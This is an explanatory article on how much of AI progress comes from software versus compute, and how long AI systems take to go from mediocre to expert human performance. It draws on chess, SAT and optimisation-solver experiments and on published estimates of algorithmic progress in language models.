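# Software or hardware: what drives AI progress, and how long AI takes to go from mediocre to expert human performance

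## What do "software", "hardware" and "the human range" mean?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has two broad sources. Developers find better ways to build and train their systems, which forecasters call software, and they use more computing power, which people loosely call hardware. Forecasters disagree about which has raised capability more. They also disagree about how many years pass between when a system first performs a task about as well as a mediocre human and when some system performs it as well as the best humans.

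Forecasters ask the two questions together because predicting when AI will reach expert level requires knowing how much improvement separates a mediocre performer from an outstanding one, and how fast AI improves. If most improvement comes from larger training runs, a shortage of chip factories, electricity or investors' money would slow it. Improvement that comes mostly from software might continue through such a shortage, and it might speed up if AI systems took over some of the research.

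### Compute, and the two meanings of "hardware"

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train or run a system. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on two numbers with decimal places. Most of the measurements are of training compute, the part used to adjust a model to its data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³.

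This growth comes partly from chips that perform more operations per dollar, which is hardware progress in the strict sense, and partly from developers spending more to use more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending. In a separate analysis of the largest models, Epoch AI found that the speed of the chips rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips in a training run 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Even the increase in chip speed is not purely hardware progress, since a faster chip may also cost more.

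So the claim that hardware drives AI could mean that better chips drive it or that larger budgets do. Better chips depend on engineering, while larger budgets depend on somebody's willingness to pay. No company's spending can outgrow the economy indefinitely, but budgets can grow much faster in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI developer Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

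### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress is any improvement in algorithms, data or training methods that yields more capability from the same compute. Much of the literature calls this "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI prefers the broader term "software progress" because better data may account for much of it.

Researchers measure a software improvement by the compute it saves. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score, and a new training method reaches the same score with 25. The compute-efficiency gain is 100/25, or 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-efficiency gain. If the laboratory then trains a larger model with the new method and 300 units, the model's effective compute is 300 × 4 = 1,200 units, which is how much the old method would have needed to do as well.

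Epoch AI points out a weakness in the definition. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model then reaches a given score with very little training compute. That looks like a large efficiency gain, but the small model depends on the larger one already existing. Distillation does not let a developer with the same budget surpass the larger model, even though the word "effective" suggests that it would.

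### Dividing the credit

In the example, effective compute grew 12-fold, from 100 units to 1,200. Software supplied a factor of 4 and compute a factor of 3. Factors that multiply cannot share credit by simple addition, since 4 plus 3 is not 12, but their logarithms do add up. The rule is therefore:

software's share = log(software factor) / log(software factor × compute factor)

Here software's share is log 4 / log 12, or 56%, which leaves 44% for compute. The base of the logarithm makes no difference. Counting doublings gives the same result, because a factor of 4 is two doublings and a factor of 3 is about 1.6, so software accounts for 2 of the 3.6 doublings. Epoch AI divides training compute into three components. By the same rule, chip speed accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth in compute, the number of chips for two-fifths and the length of the training run for a third.

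*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known figures for this calculation. It estimates that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while compute itself grew about a millionfold. Under the rule, software's share is 42% and compute's is 58%. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, with some reason, since they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain from algorithms anywhere in their data. The estimate also leaves out everything developers do to a model after its initial training on text.

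The rule assumes that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is often false. Suppose that the new method in the example gives a gain of only 2 at 100 units, but 4 at 300 units. Effective compute still ends at 1,200. If the laboratory adopts the method first, software doubles effective compute and the larger budget then multiplies it by six, so software's share is log 2 / log 12, or 28%. If the laboratory enlarges the budget first, compute supplies a factor of 3 and software a factor of 4, so software's share is 56%. The start and end are the same in both cases, but software's share has no single value because part of the gain comes from the two factors working together, and the calculation provides no basis for assigning that part to either one.

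*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the LSTM, an older neural network design, with a modern transformer, the design behind current language models. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer's gain over the LSTM is 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Any single number for the transformer's advantage therefore applies to a particular scale, whether or not that scale is stated.

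A common way to handle this difficulty is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have arrived. In the example, it gives software the average of 28% and 56%, or 42%. Ho and colleagues used it because their statistical model is nonlinear, and attributed 5–40% of the performance gains in language models to algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used it for image recognition and mostly found that algorithms accounted for between 25% and 70% of the gains. These percentages are shares of a reduction in error, whereas the logarithmic rule divides growth in effective compute, so the two methods can give different results even on the same data. The Shapley value is also a convention, and another reasonable convention would give different percentages.

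### The human range and the crossing time

The human range is the span of performance on a task from a stated low human level to a stated high one. The crossing time is the number of years between the first AI system to reach the low level and the first to reach the high level, so it also depends on which levels are chosen.

The human range is easy to see in chess because players share a common scale, the Elo rating, which is computed from game results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In the standard formula, a player rated 400 points higher can expect to score about 0.91 per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* puts a novice at 800, an intermediate player at 1700, an expert at 2300 and the highest-rated human ever at 2882.

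AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) defines the human range as ratings from 800 to 2882. Machines entered that range by 1957 and left it about 49 years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. The 1957 date comes from a chart for which AI Impacts could find no source. The crossing time is shorter if the range starts at the level of a reasonably practised amateur. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a Swedish rating list of chess programs that begins in 1984 with a machine rated 1631. Counting from that machine to 2006 gives 22 years, though an unlisted machine may have reached that level earlier.

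The length of time also depends on where the top of the human range is set. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, which is 40 years after the same 1957 start. AI Impacts does not end the count there, since one match does not show that the machine's rating was higher than Kasparov's.

Where no rating system exists, researchers have to define the human levels themselves, sometimes by testing very few people. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its low end from five untrained people, whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. The high end was one trained annotator's error rate of 5.1%. AlexNet passed the median in 2012 and another program passed the annotator in 2015, so the crossing took three years. If AI Impacts had used the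 best of the five volunteers as the low end, the crossing would have started later and taken less time, because AlexNet's accuracy was only about 85%. The high end is uncertain too, since nobody practises ImageNet for years and we therefore don't know how well a talented person could do with that much practice.

"Typical adult" is an especially hard low end to define. The average chess player is far better than the average adult, who may barely know the rules. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* uses chess and programming to argue that beating "most humans" is not a well-defined achievement on most specialised tasks, because laypeople have so little experience of them. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to measure how long machines took to go from the worst performance to average and then superhuman skill, found that some programs had faced only expert humans, so their records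 have no low end. A short crossing time is therefore weak evidence of fast progress unless we know which people define each end of the range.

Language models do many different tasks, and two other scales have become common for measuring them. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Combining benchmarks helps because new models soon reach the top of any single benchmark, which then can't distinguish good models from better ones.

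The time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A one-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may take far less time. In Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*, the researchers behind the measure describe its aim as "a meaningful interpretation of absolute performance, not just relative performance". An Elo rating measures only relative performance. Because the time horizon is based on how long skilled people take, it doesn't show what level would count as mediocre human performance.

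### Where the dispute began

The argument over software and hardware predates these measurements. In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, was programming computers to judge depth from pairs of images. He concluded that the laboratory's computer was far too slow even for that. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec estimated the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of one million, which he thought engineers could close in ten years.

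Moravec later gave the fullest short version of his case in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, whose function scientists understand fairly well. It performs about a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec extended the trend in the price of computing and expected machines of that power to become cheap in the 2020s.

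Moravec also needed to show that more powerful machines would lead to intelligent ones, and he argued this from history. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the computers available to individual AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second, because researchers bought cheaper machines and spread them among more people. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. Moravec inferred that AI had stalled for lack of hardware. The timing fits, but methods were also improving in those years, so the timing alone cannot show whether hardware or better methods caused the progress.

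Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he raised his estimate for the brain from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. His expected date also moved, from the mid-1980s, assuming an effort the size of the Apollo programme, to about 2030 for a $1,000 computer.

McCarthy (2007) still held this view, writing in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs enormous computation to match a person, its designers have not understood the task. This argument is hard to refute. According to Epoch AI's figures, training AlphaGo, the program that beat the top-ranked player of the board game Go in 2017, took at least 3 × 10²⁰ operations. A machine of the late 1970s would have needed some ten million years to perform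 them. McCarthy could have answered that a better-understood program would need far fewer operations, though nobody has written one.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, reduced the hardware argument to two premises. The first is that computing power beyond that of the human brain will become inexpensive within several decades. The second is that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within about two decades after that. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) notes that critics mostly attack the second premise. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if software were the limit.

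The first premise is also ambiguous. It could mean that progress depended on the median researcher's computer, or on the largest computer available to anyone. The economist Robin Hanson raised this with Moravec in an exchange on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He observed that if the median researcher's computer were what mattered, the field could advance by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. GPT-3 illustrates the distinction. A computer at Moravec's brain-scale figure would need about a century to train it, if one instruction counts as one operation. Moravec expected training to happen on "factory" computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside robots, and a computer of that size would finish in about five weeks.

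## How much did software and hardware each contribute in older fields of computing?

Moravec's history of AI could not separate the effects of better machines and better methods, but an experiment in some older fields of computing can. Researchers run programs from about 2000 and about 2020 on computers from both periods. They can then measure how much performance improves when they update only the software or only the hardware. The experiment requires old programs that still run and problems on which both the old and new programs can be tested.

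### Swapping programs and machines

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested old and new SAT solvers on both an old and a new computer. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and searches for values that make the whole formula true. Three of the solvers were released between 1996 and 2003, and three between 2016 and 2019. All six ran on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and on an Intel Xeon computer from 2019, with 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems a solver finished on average, and in brackets how many at least one of the three finished.

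| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 (87) | 80 (124) |
| New solvers | 94 (124) | 191 (198) |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, while old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The two groups tie at 124 if a problem counts as solved when any solver in the group finished it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

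The average rose from 53 problems to 191, a gain of 138. New software alone added 41 problems, and new hardware alone added 27. The other 70, about half of the gain, came only when the new solvers ran on the new computer. The Shapley value divides those 70 equally between software and hardware, which gives software 55% of the credit for the total gain.

The result also varies with the choice of programs. Grasp, the oldest solver, finished 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19 won a solver competition in 2019 but did worse on the old computer than the other two new solvers, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for modern machines. Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented several generations of algorithm in a uniform style. His version of an algorithm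 from the early 1960s, helped by a routine that simplifies the formula first, finished 45 problems on the 2019 computer. His version of the method that replaced it in the late 1990s finished 31 on the 1999 computer, so hardware contributed more in this comparison. Without the simplifying routine, the older algorithm finished 4, which means software contributed much more.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) covers solvers for two kinds of problem. Linear programming finds the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints, such as the lowest cost of delivering every order. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries, which makes the problem much harder. For each test problem, the paper compares the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from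 2020.

To measure hardware, they ran an old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. The i7 was 21 times as fast on average over 33 linear programs, though the figure for single problems ran from 16 to nearly 47. A second test, with a different method of solution, gave an average of 20. To measure software, they ran both generations of solver on the i7. The new ones were about 9 times as fast on linear programs and about 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs. Multiplying by 20 for hardware gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000, and the logarithmic rule then gives software's share:

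- linear programs: log 9 / log 180 = 42%
- mixed-integer programs: log 50 / log 1,000 = 57%

So hardware contributed more to one and software more to the other, over the same two decades and on the same computers.

Koch and colleagues could test only three of the four combinations of old and new solvers and hardware, because the new solvers would not run on the old PC. They measured the hardware gain with the old solvers and the software gain on the new hardware, so any gain that needed both counts as software. The new solvers could also use up to eight processor cores, while most of the old ones were limited to a single core. Some of the 42% and 57% credited to software therefore comes from extra cores that most of the old solvers could not use.

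Koch and colleagues nevertheless think that they have understated progress in algorithms. The old solvers failed to finish 149 problems in a standard collection within 24 hours, so nobody can compute a speed-up for those. Including more such problems and raising the time limit could produce any average speed-up one liked. In a sample of nine problems that both generations solved, the combined speed-up ranged from 33 times to more than 43,000 times, with the most extreme problem going from 32 hours to under three seconds. However, developers had tuned the newer solvers on the test collections, which biases the results towards overstating progress.

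According to Koch and colleagues, mixed-integer problems tend to become solvable through better algorithms, then get faster to solve through both algorithms and hardware, and, once they are easy, get most of any further speedup from hardware. Software's share will therefore look much larger if measurement starts while a problem is still unsolvable than if it starts once the problem is easy.

Software and hardware have both continued to make solvers faster since then. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speed-up of mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, and reports that graphics processors now help with linear programs. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors.

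### Chess

Chess is closer to AI, and Hippke has tested both new chess software on slow hardware and old software on fast hardware. The first test, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), is named for the situation where computers are already powerful enough for a task but the programs are not yet good enough. Hippke took version 8 of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions it could examine. Stockfish still played at Kasparov's level when slowed to the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue, by contrast, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Hippke estimated that the advantage of modern chess software was equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times more compute.

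That estimate relied on general speed ratings for old processors. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke instead used measurements of how fast Stockfish itself had run on them, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached the same level in about 2006, so better software was still worth roughly a decade of hardware progress. Neither estimate involved a complete match on an old PC, and Hippke did not reduce the memory to what such a machine would have had.

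In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing set of experiments on that question. For the reverse test, Hippke ran Rebel 6, from a line of programs that had won a world championship in 1992, on a modern computer against Stockfish. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Rebel was clearly much weaker, but the Elo formula can't show by how much without at least an occasional draw.

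Hippke then settled for a shorter span, comparing Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Among processors costing less than $1,000, a good one from 2021 ran Stockfish about 8 times as fast as a good one from 2013. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. Together, the hardware and software gains multiply to about 256, which makes software's share log 32 / log 256, or 63%.

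Hippke divided the credit by Elo points instead. Running Stockfish 3 on 8 times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379 points between Stockfish 3 and the newer version on a rating list with many different programs, but only 30% of the 631 points between them when Stockfish plays its own older versions. Software's share is therefore 50–70%. Like Koch and colleagues, Hippke measured the hardware gain on the old program and credited the rest to software. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, so the split could differ at tournament speed.

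### Surveys of many fields

Few fields have had experiments like these. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers more fields with somewhat less precision: SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (including linear and mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. Grace collected competition results, rating lists and published records. Where the records reflected both hardware and software progress, she estimated hardware's contribution and subtracted it from the total.

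Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year over three. Hardware seemed to account for about half of the progress in both games, though the estimates for chess were very noisy. It also accounted for about half in the physics simulations. In factoring, the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while computing power rose ten-thousandfold, and Grace could not tell how much of the growth came from hardware. Overall, she found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so software supplied between a third and a half of the total. Robin Hanson found it puzzling that the two gains were so similar.

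Grace calls the study "a collection of first glances" and warns that it probably overstates software progress. One reason is that people keep records for problems where progress is easy to see, and another is that some authors publish records to show how fast their field has moved. In her SAT data, for example, solvers improved by 5–15% a year in competitions on fixed hardware, while surveys whose problems were chosen afterwards showed much faster progress.

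Linear programming has a similar difficulty. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" gains from faster processors, but it cited data only on linear solvers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a well-known 21-year record of progress in that field came from the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells solvers and so had a reason to show large gains.

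Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this kind of selection by starting from 57 textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each consisting of all the known methods for one problem, and used more than 1,100 research papers to trace when someone found a better method. They compared methods by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n, in the worst case, and did not time any programs. For example, one method of sorting a list might take about n² steps and a better one about n log₂ n. The better method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

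Progress was very uneven. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because somebody had replaced a method whose steps grow exponentially with one whose steps grow far more slowly. Hardware improved faster than most families, but its lead shrank as the problems grew:

| Size of problem | Median yearly improvement of a family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
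|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved more than hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with scale, so textbook algorithms are not the only ones whose gains increase with scale.

The implications of these rates for AI are less clear, partly because Sherry and Thompson included only methods that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes neural networks and most other programs that learn from data. Counting worst-case steps also misses much practical improvement. Koch and colleagues describe theoretical progress in linear programming since 2001 as quite limited, yet the solvers became nine times as fast through engineering such as better handling of sparse data and better simplification of the problem. The first method in a family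 was often a crude exhaustive search, so some of the largest improvements only replaced a method that nobody could have used on a large problem.

### The case for compute

Thompson's 2022 paper with Ge and Manso, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, had a different emphasis from his work a year earlier. It attributed 49–94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to compute. It counts the computing power people bought with larger budgets, whereas the swap experiments mostly measure what a newer PC can do.

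For each field they fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here b is the gain in performance that goes with ten times as much compute, which is 242 Elo points in chess. They then calculated R², the proportion of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. For chess, R² is 88%, and they attribute the other 12% to everything else, including algorithms that improved independently of compute.

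However, compute is the only input in the equation. Software improved over the same years, and if both rose steadily, the fitted line attributes the gains from both to compute. The chess data show that this error could be large. Compute rose by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year and ratings by about 38 points. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds only 100 points. Compute then adds 14 points a year, and software adds the other 24. With both rising steadily, the fitted line would still pass through every point, with a slope of about 270 points per tenfold increase in compute. R² would be 100%, although software supplied 63% of the gain. The 12% that Thompson and colleagues found is scatter around the line, so it is little evidence of how much software contributed.

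They are partly aware of this. Their conclusion credits computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is a much weaker claim than crediting hardware alone. They also argue that engineers in these fields have tested the effect of compute directly, and that owners would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers without good evidence that they helped. Both arguments support the claim that compute improves performance, but they don't establish how much of the improvement it accounts for. The best support for a large share in chess comes from the Deep Blue team, who estimated that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points. At that rate, compute would account for about three-quarters of the yearly gain. But the rate is not constant. In Hippke's later Stockfish experiment, halving the compute lowered the rating by 14 points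 at the fastest setting and 335 at the slowest.

In a supplement, Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis using changes in compute and performance, which removes the steady trend the two share. They tested whether performance rose more when compute rose more.

| Field | R², original analysis | R², analysis of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 94% | 37% |
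| Oil exploration (BP) | 85% | 18% |
| Protein folding | 87% | 95% |

The figures for protein folding are weak evidence because they come from five programs and the four changes between them. For weather predictions four to seven days ahead, the effect of compute was no longer statistically significant. In chess, the estimated gain from ten times the compute fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55. Compute accounts for about nine-tenths of the yearly improvement if the gain is 242 points, and about a third if it is 93.

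This second analysis tends to understate the role of compute, because it assumes that programmers exploit a faster machine immediately and because errors in individual ratings matter more when looking only at changes. A low R² therefore doesn't mean that compute was unimportant. The result weakened much less for Go than for chess. In Go, the estimated gain from ten times the compute fell only from 246 points to 209 and remained clearly significant.

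The supplement includes a direct test of how much compute contributes to protein folding. The group behind Rosetta@home, which uses volunteers' computers, ran its own program unchanged with increasing amounts of compute. On the hardest proteins, ten times the compute improved the score by 3% according to the text, but by only 0.3 points out of 100 according to the accompanying table. Either figure is less than half of the 6.7 points in the main analysis. Rosetta may benefit less from extra compute than the programs in that analysis, which include the neural network AlphaFold, but one would also expect a difference of this size if the main analysis had attributed gains from better software to compute.

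Better software can also lead developers to buy more compute. Go programs improved sharply after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that judges a move by playing out many possible continuations and makes good use of additional processors. In 2008 the developers of the program MoGo adopted the method and also moved to supercomputers. Thompson and colleagues quantify the larger machine but not the new method, so their equation cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

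## How fast is software improving in language models?

Old chess programs and solvers still run, so researchers could move them between old and new computers. The same experiment on the largest language models would mean training a 2018 design on a 2026 budget, which developers have little reason to do. Researchers instead gather the release dates, test scores and training compute of existing models, and infer how much compute better software has saved. Most of their central estimates imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 20 each year. The margins of error are wide, and several run from a factor of about 2 to 40 or more.

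### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed level

The simplest method measures how the training compute needed to reach a fixed test score falls over time. The researcher lists the models that reached the score in order of release and keeps each one that needed less compute than all earlier ones. The slope of a line fitted to these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly rate of software progress. If the lowest compute fell from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁴ in one year, software progress was tenfold that year.

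Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he drew a separate line showing how the compute needed to reach that score fell over time. The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with more data fell 57-fold, hence the "60×" in the title. After considering other studies too, Scher settled on an estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

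As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on benchmarks and used roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year, though a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI instead compares two models that took about the same amount of compute to train, GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Ho used the relationship between training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. Dividing that estimate by the compute gpt-oss-20b used, and spreading the gain over the years between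 the two models, gives a 2- to 5-fold reduction in the compute needed each year. Over five years, this compounds to a reduction of between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold.

The figure could be too high if OpenAI used distillation to train gpt-oss-20b. A comparison at a much lower level of capability gives a rate near the bottom of Ho's range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, compares GPT-2, released in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper computing, which leaves a factor of 100, or 1.9-fold a year.

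### Fitting a formula to many models

Tracking record-holders ignores most of the available models. The alternative is to assume a formula relating capability, compute and time, and find the rate of software progress that best fits the data. As *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains, this in effect averages over many levels of performance, but it requires a lot of data and the assumed formula is unlikely to be exactly right.

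Ho and colleagues used this method in 2024 for the best-known estimate. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from:

error = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next word. To represent software progress, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the date, as if better software made the model larger and its training text longer. They then estimated the growth rates from a dataset of 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute that comes from software.

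"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold improvement a year, which later writers usually round to 3. This estimate comes from the researchers' preferred version of their formula. They tried around 90 versions, and the ten best gave a similar median of 7.8 months. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months.

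As in Thompson and colleagues' chess data, compute and software improved over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later study that Ho also led, deals with it in two steps, using the kind of capability score behind the ECI. The formula is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The first step is to estimate k, the effect of compute, from families of models that differ in size but share the same data and methods. The study had three such families, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each, and their average k was 0.168. The second step is to calculate b, the quality of the software, for other models. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that gain with compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so a year of software progress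 was equivalent to about a 6-fold increase in compute.

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 models alone imply a 4-fold improvement a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20-fold, and Ho's team could not explain the difference. The team also tracked record-holders directly, as Scher did later, and got a median of about 10-fold a year, with results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. Scher thinks this analysis deserved more than an appendix, since the main estimate relies on only 12 models for k.

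In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability by METR's time horizon. They compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and found that the horizon grows roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Compute alone would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce this. Compute actually grew roughly 4-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for software.

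That simplified calculation matches the paper's own estimate of 3.5-fold a year, for which Whitfill and colleagues give an interval equivalent to 2- to 37-fold. The result depends heavily on how fast the horizon grows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports growth in capability that corresponds to a horizon doubling about every five months. With that doubling time and the same growth in compute, software progress is almost 10-fold a year.

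Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of using a model, not of training it. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best performance for their price. Some of that fall came from competition between sellers and from cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year due to software.

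The table lists these estimates, along with the overall judgement that Ho gave in the Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026.

| Source | What it measures | Improvement per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training on text, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, recalculated later) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, formula | Mostly training on text | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
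| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, record-holders | Mostly training on text | about 10× | 2× to 400× across levels |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× measured, 20× overall view | 2× to 200× (80%, overall view) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of using a model | 3× | Price falls of 1.7× to 31×, depending on the score |
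| Ho's judgement, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Later publications have mostly reused these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of 2- to 6-fold a year, close to the interval Ho and colleagues originally published. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on AI regulation, cites a range from 3 to 60, with Ho and Scher among its sources. Epoch AI's list of its work in this area, *AI software progress*, has no newer estimate of the yearly rate.

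### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Developers of leading models often keep their training compute secret, and new models soon score near the maximum on most benchmarks, so few models have both a known compute figure and a comparable score. Some of the trend lines that researchers draw through record-holders therefore depend on two or three models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. The difference probably reflects OpenAI having more efficient methods than xAI rather than a month of software progress, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year.

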